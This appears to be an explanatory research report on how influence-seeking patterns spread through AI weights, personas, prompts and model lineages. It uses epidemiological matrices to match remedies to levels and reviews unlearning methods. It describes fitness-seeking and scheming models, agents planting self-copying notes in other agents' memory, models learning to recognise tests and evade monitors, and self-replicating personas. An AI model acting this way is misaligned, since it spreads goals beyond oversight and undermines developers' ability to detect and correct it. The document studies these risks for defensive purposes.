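# Matching interventions to the level at which influence-seeking patterns replicate in AI systems

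## Influence-seeking patterns and the four levels at which they are copied

An influence-seeking pattern in an AI system is a recurring disposition or piece of text whose effects tend to increase its number of copies, its use or its power, whether or not anything intends this. A habit of flattering users would count if people keep using the models that flatter them and developers keep building on the models people use. An instruction in an AI agent's stored notes would also count if it leads the agent to write the same instruction into other agents' notes. AI safety researchers worry that such patterns could build up without anyone choosing them. The patterns are difficult to remove because their copies can be in quite different places, and a remedy that works in one place may do nothing in another, as when retraining a model leaves a text file on someone's laptop unchanged.

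The usual starting point is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how AI might go wrong without a sudden coup. Its examples of patterns that expand their own influence are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears in a large, complex system, it tends to gain influence and can come to dominate the system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds it back. Machine learning could produce such a pattern because training searches through an enormous number of policies (ways of turning a situation into an action) and refines those that score well. If the search finds a policy that seeks influence and understands its situation, that policy will also score well, because good performance in training is a good way to get influence. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish it from a policy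 that just does the job.

How often would training find such policies? Christiano says outright that he does not know. On the worrying side, a great many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. On the reassuring side, training works by small changes to policies that already succeed, so a model might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to pay. But if its grasp of the goal is still imperfect when it reaches that point, a little more influence-seeking would improve the score just as well as a little more understanding. Christiano ends up thinking it very plausible that influence-seeking turns up by default, and possible, though less likely, that it turns up almost every time even when developers try hard to prevent it. (He also argues that suppression fails once the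 patterns can outthink whatever is suppressing them.)

That argument is about plausibility and isn't backed by measurements. Later writers have tied it more closely to actual training methods. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, points to training on human ratings. This training rewards a model's answers for their effect on the raters, so it favours answers that steer people over answers that are simply honest.

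*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines an influence-seeker more narrowly, as a pattern of computation that chooses actions according to how much they will cause that same pattern to be selected. A model driven by such a pattern would turn down a high reward for bad behaviour if taking it would prompt the developers to retrain the model. The broader definition also includes patterns that involve no planning, such as a text that people keep forwarding. There is little evidence of strongly influence-seeking patterns, and most well-documented cases of copying involve mild or harmless ones.

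### What natural selection requires

Christiano's claim that some patterns come to dominate is a claim about selection. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences are heritable. The population evolves while all three conditions hold.

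Lewontin's conditions for selection allow inheritance to be genetic or cultural, and they don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. A pattern in AI systems could therefore become more common relative to others without displacing them, just by being copied at a higher rate.

One of Lewontin's examples shows how little selection requires. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA in a test tube with a copying enzyme and raw ingredients. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, in a little over eight minutes the ordinary RNA would quadruple and the mutant would multiply about seventeenfold. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. None of the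 molecules had a goal, and their relative fitness depended on the conditions.

Selection does not require exact copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that selection can work wherever heritability is positive, meaning that offspring resemble their parents to some degree on average. This matters for AI, where some patterns are copied character for character and others only in their general manner.

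Lewontin also warned that biologists in 1970 had more than enough theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, but very little direct evidence for it. Similarly, describing prompts or personas in Darwinian terms proves nothing until somebody shows that the variants leave different numbers of copies.

### Replicators and interactors

Biologists argued for years about whether selection acts on genes or on organisms, partly because "unit of selection" referred to two different roles. Richard Dawkins used "replicator" for anything that is copied and "vehicle" for the body that replicators build and that helps them multiply. The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor" to "vehicle". He defined a replicator as "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications", and an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive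 whole, causing some replicators to multiply more than others (Godfrey-Smith, 2000, *The Replicator in Retrospect*). When a moth population evolves darker coloring in sooty industrial districts, the genes are the replicators and the moths are the interactors.

Dawkins treated vehicles as subordinate to the replicators they carry. Hull gave replicators and interactors, his counterpart to vehicles, equal standing and allowed a single thing to be both. Hull's version suits AI better because it doesn't assume that the copied thing builds the acting thing. When users pass a prompt around, the prompt is the replicator and the running conversation is the interactor. In that conversation, a model reads the prompt and produces replies that make the user more or less likely to pass it on. Those replies are the pattern's expression, or visible behaviour, and a remedy can change them without removing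 any copies of the prompt.

Lewontin later objected to the phrase "self-replicating gene", because a complex machinery of proteins does the copying and uses the gene as a model. The point is even clearer for AI weights, which stay on a disk until an engineer or a script copies them.

Personas are the hardest level to justify listing separately. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to AI characters that spread between users, argues that the persona is only a symptom and that the real replicator is the underlying pattern of information. That seems right where one fixed text produces the character every time, but less convincing where the character appears in a new model without the original text. *Persona self replication experiment* describes a case of the second kind. The experimenters fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to support a persona from online communities,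 then had the persona direct its own copying onto ordinary GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The original persona had trouble telling the copy from itself. This is a weak test of fidelity, but the result suggests that a persona need not belong to one text or one set of weights, which is enough reason to give personas their own row.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon reserved "levels" for interactors and "units" for replicators. The four levels below are kinds of things that hold copies of a pattern, so they are closer to Brandon's units.

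### Weights, personas, prompts and lineages

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a model with only this training a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so habits can pass from teacher to student without anyone copying the teacher's internal numbers.

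Those numbers are the **weights**. A large model has billions of them, and they determine how it responds to what it reads. As an example of a pattern at this level, *The behavioral selection model* mentions a model studied by Anthropic researchers that had learned to game its reward when writing code but behaved well in ordinary chat. Anyone who copies that model's weights also copies the flaw, even if they only see how it behaves in chat.

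A **persona** is the character a model plays, such as the friendly AI assistant, including its traits, values and way of describing itself. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a study of how AI systems model their own identity, traces the assistant persona to a research paper that tested whether prompting could make base models imitate an assistant. After ChatGPT succeeded with this persona, other developers' models came to match it, partly because those developers imitated ChatGPT and partly because its text had leaked into their training data. Developers now also shape personas directly. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes further training that puts traits, values and manner into the weights, so that the model has a stable character in every conversation.

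The **prompt** level covers any text a model reads when it runs, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, documents fetched by a search tool, and notes saved from earlier sessions. The "spiral personas" of 2025 spread partly at this level. Short texts pushed models into a character, which then encouraged users to pass the texts on.

A **lineage** is a series of models linked by descent through copied weights, fine-tuning, distillation or reused training data. Claude 3.5 and Claude 4 belong to the same lineage. *The Artificial Self* reports a harmless example of a trait passing between models through data, in which later assistants from other companies falsely claimed to be ChatGPT because their training text included the outputs of earlier models.

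A carrier is any single thing that holds a pattern, such as one prompt or one set of weights. Transmission means making a new carrier from an existing one, and how this happens differs a good deal between levels.

| Level | What passes on | By what process | How exactly | How fast | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, with every disposition they produce | Copying a file to another server, or downloading it | Perfectly, until somebody trains the copy further | Minutes to hours per copy | The developer; for openly released weights, anyone with the file and enough computing power |
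| Persona | Traits, values, manner, account of itself | Character training, descriptions in prompts, training on the character's past conversations | Roughly; details drift between models | Seconds through a prompt, days to months through training | Developers through training; businesses and users through prompts |
| Prompt | Wording, or the gist of it | Pasting, forwarding, automatic retrieval, saving to memory | Perfectly when software copies it, loosely when a person or model rephrases it | Seconds to days | Whoever writes, hosts or stores the text, including an AI agent that can edit its own notes |
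| Lineage | Dispositions that a successor takes from earlier models | Further training of old weights, distillation, reuse of data | Closely through weights, patchily through data | Days for a small fine-tune, months for a major new model | The developer of each successor, and whoever supplies its data |

The speed at which a pattern is copied affects how quickly it can adapt as well as how quickly it spreads. *Persona Parasitology* points out that a pattern that reaches new hosts as text every day gets much faster feedback than one that must wait for a large training run. Prompts can go through many rounds of variation and selection while a lineage goes through one, so if patterns adapt to a countermeasure, the adaptation will most likely appear first at the prompt level.

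The levels overlap because a page of instructions in a prompt can store much the same persona that character training stores in the weights. Patterns also move from one level to another, which this report calls a crossing. For example, a chat log starts as prompt text, someone posts it online, a developer trains a model on it, and a habit from the text is then stored in the weights.

Spreading well at one level can also cause a pattern to fail at another. Lewontin describes mutant particles in the fungus *Aspergillus* that outcompete normal particles inside a cell but kill any fungus that carries only mutant ones. Similarly, a prompt could spread quickly among one model's users by making the model behave badly, but the behavior could be bad enough that the developer withdraws the model.

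The lineage row needs the most caution. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), applies Lewontin's conditions to AI and finds that today's language models mostly persist and change without reproducing. Retraining carries acquired improvements into the next version, which resembles Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics more than Darwinian evolution. This description fits a company that replaces one flagship model with the next, because each model inherits from the last but the models hardly form a population. It fits openly released models less well, since many people can fine-tune the same parent in different ways, and users then adopt some of the results and ignore others.

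### How the levels relate to AI identity

A chatbot could reasonably give several answers when asked what it is. *The Artificial Self* lists six: the weights, the persona, a single conversation (an "instance"), the model together with its tools, prompts and memory (a "scaffolded system"), the lineage, and all simultaneous instances of one set of weights taken as a collective.

Three of these carry over directly, though lineage is slightly narrower in *The Artificial Self*, where successive models keep some continuity of persona. An instance is better thought of as an interactor. It occurs when particular weights process a particular prompt, and once it ends it leaves copies only if somebody keeps the transcript or the system saves a note. The collective of instances is a larger interactor. A scaffolded system has a model, which belongs to the weights row, and instructions and memories, which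 belong to the prompt row, and a person could copy either part without the other. Prompts are not among the six, presumably because hardly anything would call itself a prompt. The six are candidates for what "I" refers to, whereas the choice of remedy depends on where the copies are.

What an AI system sees itself as can affect which copies it tries to protect. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a system that sees itself as its weights might try to stop people from changing or deleting them, while one that sees itself as a persona might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. In the paper's experiments, assigning a model a different identity could shift its behaviour as much as assigning it a different goal.

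Philosophers have not settled where the boundaries between AI selves lie. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) discusses several rival ways to draw them and argues that two systems could realise the same self and still count separately as candidates for moral concern. A developer can delete a harmful memory file without settling these questions.

### Selected without wanting, common without being selected

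Selection can favor an influence-seeking pattern that has no plans for its own future, although some patterns may be small agents that do plan. Dawkins opens *Replicators and Vehicles* by observing that natural selection gives a mechanical account of how living things came to look designed for a purpose, and DNA itself is not "for" anything. Reinforcement learning can also act on simple patterns. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish whenever rubbish is in view. If reaching earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, and the circuit doesn't need to represent training, reward or itself.

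Selection can also act on patterns smaller than a character. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a persuasive turn of phrase or a way of expressing uncertainty could spread across systems whose personas otherwise differ. It might spread because it survives the filters on training data, users like it, people imitate it, or developers find it easy to work with.

Sincerity is therefore poor evidence of safety. *Persona Parasitology* points out that a character that professes good will may mean it, in whatever sense a character can mean things, and still be produced by a text that spreads by exploiting people. An investigator who questions a model about its intentions learns something about the persona but very little about how the pattern is copied.

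A pattern can be common without having been selected for. Godfrey-Smith insists that some replicators are permanently neutral, with no effect on their own success, and become common or rare by chance. In AI, when a company copies one set of weights onto thousands of servers because the model is good at programming, it also copies every quirk in those weights. Pretraining can also make a habit common because the documents were full of it. *The behavioral selection model* allows for this, noting that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain reward-gaming tricks that training would have favoured, because they never happened to try them and stayed close to their pretrained behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the selection model leaves out several other ways motivations can arise.

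The false claim to be ChatGPT is probably one of these unselected patterns. It was widespread and passed from the outputs of older models into newer ones, but making the claim did not obviously cause anyone to produce more models that made it. To show selection, someone would have to compare carriers that have a pattern with otherwise similar carriers that lack it, in the same setting, and find that the first group leaves more copies. Spiegelman's group could do that with a test tube and a clock. The comparison is much harder for the friendly assistant because its spread had many causes at once, including deliberate imitation of a successful product and stray text in the training data.

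## What it means for a remedy to match a level

Suppose an AI agent keeps a file of notes, and one note tells it to praise a product and to write the same note into any other agent's file it can reach. The company running the agent notices the praise and installs a filter that strips it from the agent's replies. Customers no longer see the praise, but the note is still in the file and the agent spreads it as fast as before. If the company had instead blocked the agent from writing to other agents' files, customers would have kept seeing the praise for a while, but the note would have stopped spreading.

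The filter changes the pattern's expression, while the block on writing changes its transmission. A remedy matches a level if it lowers transmission through that level, not just expression. It can do this by reducing how many new carriers appear at the level, or how many new ones the existing carriers produce, at their own level or elsewhere. Van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, similarly separates disease-control measures that make hosts harder to infect from those that make infected hosts less infectious. Deleting carriers also counts, because a note that lasts half as long has half as much time to produce others. Kuniya (2021), in *Structure of epidemic models*, gives the equivalent result for a simple epidemic, where removing infected people twice as fast halves the reproduction number.

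A remedy matches a level if it reduces copying at that level, wherever the engineer intervenes. Training a model to ignore instructions in its notes changes the weights, but if the model then writes fewer such notes, the remedy matches the prompt level. Hiding a behaviour from users can also stop copying if the copying depends on users seeing it. For example, if flattery spreads because developers build on the models that users like, a filter that removes flattery also removes users' reason to prefer the flattering model. The note about the product is copied whether or not users see it, so a filter does not slow its spread. A remedy can also match a level and still fail because it reduces transmission too little.

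Checking whether a remedy matches a level means counting new carriers of the pattern with and without the remedy, rather than checking how a model behaves. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a test that could be adapted for this. AI control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, and they usually test these by letting a team of attackers choose all of the model's actions. In the proposed test, the attackers choose only a small share of the actions and must cause a safety failure elsewhere, for example by spreading a bad goal to other running copies of the model. Running this test with and without a restriction on shared notes would show whether the restriction slows transmission.

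### The argument for matching

The case for choosing remedies this way has four steps:

1. A pattern persists because something copies it at one or more levels.
2. Any given remedy acts on some levels and leaves others alone.
3. If copying continues, the pattern returns, or the remedy favours variants that evade it.
4. So people should choose remedies according to where the copying happens.

A pattern can persist without being copied. A single carrier may last a long time, such as a file of released weights that stays on a disk for years. Or the same flaw in training may produce the pattern independently in one model after another. This is the biggest problem for the argument, which covers only patterns shown to spread by copying.

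Remedies tend to work on some levels and not others, though the boundaries are loose. Withdrawing a model takes its weights out of use and also ends the conversations in which users picked up prompts to pass on. Redwood Research lists several ways to stop a bad goal from spreading between running copies of a model, including limits on how the copies communicate and a character stable enough to resist drifting. Limits on communication don't change the weights. A stable character depends mostly on the weights, but it might also protect a model against bad notes from any source.

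A suppressed pattern will probably return if its reproduction number is above 1, meaning that each carrier produces more than one new carrier on average. Carriers multiply while a filter hides the behaviour, which reappears wherever somebody turns the filter off or forgets to install it. If the number is below 1, the pattern dies out even though some copying continues. For the pattern to evolve ways around the remedy, Lewontin's conditions of variation, differing success and inheritance must also hold, and the remedy must suppress some variants more than others.

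Training against visible misbehaviour could well meet those conditions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses a reward-seeker, a model that wants a high score on its current task and cares little about what happens afterwards. Developers might catch it with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer it control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If they then train that behaviour away, they might get a model that no longer wants reward, one that no longer believes the offer, or one that wants to be in use and so behaves well whenever misbehaving could get it withdrawn. All three would pass the test. Developers who keep finding misbehaviour have to choose between using a model they know has bad motives, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind competitors.

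This is an argument about incentives, with little measurement behind it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a hint of evidence. It suggests that training on material too close to the developers' own tests made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat better at recognising when it was being tested. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the same worry about alignment tests in general, since training can improve the results without changing the underlying motives.

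Developers could also reasonably leave some patterns in place. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's unintended but modest wants to human hunger, which causes little trouble when food is cheap. If developers give such a model the high score it wants, it has less reason to cheat. This remedy changes only the pattern's expression, since every copy of the weights still carries the want. It might be good enough for as long as developers can keep it up, though Redwood Research doesn't expect it to work at every level of capability.

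Even with these repairs, the argument doesn't determine which copying to stop. When a pattern moves between levels, it can be a mistake to target the level whose carriers leave the most descendants, even though that is the obvious choice.

### A worked example with two levels

The next-generation matrix is a standard tool in epidemiology for infections that pass between different kinds of host. *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2009) defines the entry in row i and column j as the expected number of new cases of kind i that one new case of kind j produces. The matrix below does the same for a pattern that spreads through prompts and weights. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

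| | From one prompt | From one set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| New sets of weights | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The matrix K = [[0.9, 0.4], [0.5, 0.6]] gives the average number of new prompts and sets of weights to which each carrier passes the pattern in one generation. Each prompt that carries the pattern leads to 0.9 further prompts, perhaps because people forward it, and to 0.5 sets of weights, perhaps because developers train on chat logs. Each set of weights leads to 0.6 further sets through fine-tuning and to 0.4 prompts, because the model writes the pattern into notes.

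Neither level could sustain the pattern alone. A hundred prompts carrying it would become 90, then 81, and the number of sets of weights carrying it would fall faster. With both levels, the pattern spreads. If it starts in 100 prompts and no weights, it is in 90 prompts and 50 sets of weights after one generation, 101 and 75 after two, and about 121 and 96 after three. The proportions soon settle at roughly 55 prompts to every 45 sets of weights, and the total then grows by a factor of about 1.22 each generation.

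That factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. It serves as the reproduction number when there is more than one kind of carrier, so the pattern spreads if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The formula for a two-by-two matrix gives ½ × (1.5 + √(1.5² − 4 × 0.34)) ≈ 1.22, where 1.5 is 0.9 + 0.6 and 0.34 is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5.

Changing one entry at a time shows what different remedies would do. The last column uses what van den Driessche calls a target reproduction number, which gives the reduction needed when a remedy affects only some entries.

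| Remedy | Largest eigenvalue | Cut to that entry needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | |
| Stop all weights-to-weights copying | 1.08 | No cut is enough |
| Halve prompt-to-prompt copying | 0.98 | 44% |
| Stop prompts from getting into weights | 0.90 | 80% |
| Stop weights from producing prompts | 0.90 | 80% |

Stopping all copying from weights to weights matches the weights level, but the pattern still spreads, because prompts put it into new weights and those weights produce more prompts that carry it. Halving prompt-to-prompt copying is a much less thorough intervention, but it is enough to stop the spread.

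A remedy could also block new carriers of one kind whatever their source. The relevant quantity is then the type reproduction number, which is the number of direct copies a carrier makes at its own level plus those that come back by way of the other level. With Kuniya's formula for two groups, it is 0.9 + (0.4 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.6) = 1.4 for prompts and 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.9) = 2.6 for weights. The pattern dies out if developers block more than 29% of new prompts or more than 62% of new sets of weights. The higher number for weights means the pattern is harder to stop there, though it may make weights look like the bigger problem. Each set of weights leads to more further sets mostly by way of prompts, where copying nearly sustains itself. If the entry for copying within the weights were above 1, that copying would sustain itself, and no remedy confined to prompts could stop the pattern.

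The same reversal occurs in a real disease, bovine tuberculosis, which passes between cattle and badgers in Britain. Brooks-Pollock and Wood (2015), in *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers*, fitted a two-host model to published data. The best fit gave about 0.94 new cattle infections per infected cow, at most about 1 new badger infection per infected badger, and only about 0.05 cattle infections per infected badger. They show that the disease can persist even if neither species could sustain it alone, and that in this case the better species to target is the one with the lower type reproduction number. They also cite an estimate that badgers directly caused only 5.7% of cattle infections but accounted for 52% when later spread among cattle was included, though the uncertainty on both figures is very wide. A rare crossing between prompts and weights could likewise have an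 effect out of proportion to its frequency.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, including time. A generation is one round of copying, whether that takes a minute for a prompt or six months for a model. Diekmann and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when the infection grows in real time, but a higher eigenvalue doesn't necessarily mean faster growth.

It also treats the entries as fixed, but developers tighten their rules after an incident and relax them when reports die down. In Kuniya's simulations of people who cut their contacts in response to past infections, a long enough delay in the response produces repeated waves. A pattern that is already common may also be harder to remove. Van den Driessche warns that in some models, including some with imperfect vaccines, an established disease can persist even when its reproduction number is slightly below 1.

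Adaptation is probably the example's most important omission for AI. Halving prompt-to-prompt copying leaves 0.45 new prompts per prompt, and a variant that raised this above 0.5 would start spreading again. Even without such a variant, the eigenvalue is 0.98, so the pattern takes about 32 generations to fall by half. Cutting a crossing completely, if it can be done, lowers the eigenvalue to 0.9, which shortens this to about seven generations and leaves a much larger margin in this example.

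We probably won't know every entry in the matrix for a real AI pattern. Epidemiologists often don't know them all for diseases either, and *Bounds on R_0 and final epidemic size* (2026) derives bounds on the reproduction number when the matrix is only partly known.

### Misbehaviour that training produces afresh

The main objection to matching is that a lot of misbehaviour doesn't come from an earlier carrier. If a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests, and some of the tests are easy to cheat, the model can learn to cheat without seeing an example. The next model trained with the same tests may learn it too. This would look like a pattern passed from one model to the next, but deleting every trace of the first model wouldn't stop the second from learning to cheat. The remedy should change the tests and the reward, because they cause the cheating.

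*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that affect what it does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI's actions depend on it, and training selects a pattern by increasing that influence. To predict which patterns will end up controlling the AI, users of the model draw a causal diagram that runs from an action, through passed tests and reward, to influence over the finished AI's behaviour. They then ask which motives would lead to actions that get those motives selected. They also allow for a prior, which covers everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, such as habits from pretraining or a preference for simple goals.

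Three kinds of motive do best in this analysis. Fitness-seekers want selection itself or something very close to it, such as reward. Schemers want something that selection would let them get later, such as long-term power. The third kind is a "kludge" of narrower drives that happen to score well together, such as writing code to suit the tests and telling users what they want to hear. All three can look alike during training but behave very differently once the AI is in use. An honest wish to follow instructions does less well whenever breaking them earns more reward. A flawed reward therefore favours bad motives in every model trained on it, even if the model doesn't inherit them from an earlier one.

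Redwood Research distinguishes three kinds of fitness-seekers: models that want reward for the whole task, models that care only about the credit assigned to their current action, and influence-seekers in the narrow sense described earlier. Influence-seekers are the hardest to train away. Models that care only about their current action might be safer than the other two, because a single action gives little room to plan a takeover.

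Redwood Research's remedies for fitness-seeking mostly target its cause. Developers can improve the reward, especially late in training and in work that is hard to check, such as safety research. They can also use inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then still following instructions, so it may not learn to disobey. This is almost the reverse of a filter, because the visible cheating continues during training while developers hope the model doesn't learn the motive. One risk is that it could teach the model to protect its goals from training, which is a step towards scheming. In a rough division of effort on fitness-seeking, about 30% goes to preventing it or training it out, and only about 5% to studying how such motives carry over into deployment and whether they change there.

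The objection seems largely right for cheating on tests in current models. Developers could check this by training new models with the same reward but no weights, data or notes from earlier ones. If the cheating appears just as often, copying contributes little and they should fix the reward.

But a pattern can both arise afresh and spread by copying, and developers then have to address both. Suppose that, in the same invented matrix, flawed training produces 10 new sets of weights with the pattern every generation. If developers completely stop prompts from getting into weights but don't fix the training, the numbers settle at 25 sets of weights and 100 prompts instead of falling to zero. If they fix the training but leave the copying alone, any existing carriers keep multiplying by 1.22 each generation.

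Redwood Research's account of fitness-seeking gives a reason to expect such mixed cases. A model might leave training wanting only a good score, and then one running copy might adopt a more ambitious goal, by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task. If that copy writes the goal into memory files, chat channels or shared code, other copies may adopt it too, and this might need to happen only once. Better rewards would make the first step less likely, but they wouldn't delete a goal that a copy had already written down.

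The evidence for this is thin and comes from milder cases. In the best-known one, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, often called itself "MechaHitler" for a period. Redwood Research treats this as a stray trait that spread from text to text. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* expects such cultural processes to explain much of AI systems' motivations once the systems stay coherent for long enough, as culture does for people. When it was published in May 2026, AI systems still tended to accumulate errors and become incoherent in very long contexts.

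Training a model continuously while it is in use would leave less room for its motives to drift, because its actions would have to keep earning reward. But if developers train against the behavior their monitors catch, they also teach the model to evade the monitors.

### When one event fits several levels

Another objection is that the four levels overlap. If a developer fine-tunes a new model on conversation logs from a boastful older one, the new model may turn out boastful too. The boastfulness has then moved from prompts into weights. A persona has also appeared in a new model, if personas are copied in their own right, which is disputed. And the new model has joined the old one's lineage. Advice to match the remedy to the level of copying would seem to give three different answers.

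Epidemiologists have a version of this problem. *The Failure of R0* points out that building a next-generation matrix requires judging which events count as new infections, and different judgements give different reproduction numbers for the same disease. Its example adds five new infections per infected individual to the equations and subtracts five as deaths, which doesn't change the course of the epidemic. If each case originally caused infections at a rate of 2 and ended at a rate of 1, the reproduction number was 2. With the extra terms it becomes 7 divided by 6, or about 1.17. Both figures are above 1, and whenever one falls below 1 the other does too, so both ways of counting lead to the same conclusion about whether the disease spreads.

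The same goes for AI patterns, as long as investigators choose a way of counting beforehand and count each new carrier once. They also need to distinguish new carriers from old ones that have moved, much as Diekmann and colleagues distinguish a new infection from an existing one that passes from its latent to its infectious stage. A note that software moves from short-term to long-term memory is probably still one carrier, but saving it in both places creates a second.

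Overlap weakens comparisons between levels. The 44% and 80% in the worked example depend on what counts as a prompt carrier or a weights carrier, so a claim that prompts matter more than weights depends partly on how carriers are classified. It's safer to compare actions. Leaving the logs containing boasts out of the training data would have blocked that route into the new model, whichever level the event belongs to.

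## Retraining and unlearning as remedies for patterns in the weights

When a pattern is stored in a model's weights, developers can train the model further, use an unlearning procedure meant to remove the pattern, or train a new model that never learns it. Researchers have tested how well these remedies hold mostly for knowledge, such as facts about viruses, and much less for dispositions. None of the experiments below involves a pattern that spread by seeking influence. The closest case is a set of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave more widely.

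### What further training does to a disposition

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from flattering its users. To fine-tune the model, engineers collect questions paired with frank answers. For each batch of pairs, a program computes the loss, a number that is higher when the model assigns the frank answers a lower probability. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes all the changes at once. After enough batches, the model answers frankly, at least on questions like those in the training set.

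In one common version of reinforcement learning, the model tries the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When all the attempts score the same, the weights hardly change. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes this in models that had learned to cheat on every attempt and then stopped changing. For the same reason, training does not directly correct a disposition that never shows up in the training tasks.

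Both methods train the model to lower a loss without first locating the disposition inside it, and more than one kind of change can lower that loss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, suggest that a model can change its behaviour in general or learn a rule tied to features of the context, such as a code template. So the flattering model might become frank everywhere, or only in conversations that resemble the training set, and its answers on the training examples would be the same either way.

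Even when retraining changes a model's behavior broadly, it can leave the mechanisms behind the old behavior in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier findings that preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) left most of the internal features that promote toxic language intact. Many small changes elsewhere in the model had caused its activity to bypass those features.

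### Unlearning and the relearning test

Unlearning methods go after the unwanted material more directly. Engineers prepare a forget set, which shows what the model should lose, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three methods:

- Gradient difference minimises −L_forget + L_retain, where each L is the loss on that set. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set while staying good at the retain set.
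- Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible continuations of the forget set, so that it guesses blindly.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads. It pushes them in a random direction on forget text and holds them close to their original values on retain text.

After unlearning, a model can look completely ignorant of the material it was trained to forget. Researchers check this with a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the model on that material and measure how fast the ability returns. Any model can learn the material with enough training, so they compare the result with a model that never learned it. If the unlearned model improves much faster, training had only suppressed the ability.

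Lee and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can be a misleading test of unlearning. They pretrained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But in 500 steps of training on Korean, it learned the language far faster than the English-only model did. A third model, trained from random weights to reproduce the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three had given nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights still held.

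Unlearning can be undone by ordinary training, without a deliberate attack. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites studies in which knowledge came back after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective, and the biology knowledge it had hidden returned.

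Relearning tests matter for patterns that spread mainly because people often fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, and this can bring back a suppressed pattern. A developer could suppress a bad habit so that the model passes every behavioural test, and a customer could then restore the habit by accident while training the model to process invoices.

### Building a model that never had the ability

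The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a better remedy, which is to unlearn an ability and then distil the result into a student with random starting weights. The student learns the visible behaviour but not the suppressed ability. Lee and colleagues found that this slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods, both for Korean and for multiplication and division. It worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor. In arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU got only 62% of the addition and subtraction right, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

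Distilling into a blank student means training a model from scratch, which is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model partway and repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β scales the noise. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing power, and engineers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

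Those results come from toy settings. UNDO also slowed relearning in Google's Gemma-2-2B, tested on a benchmark of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. But the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training corpus.

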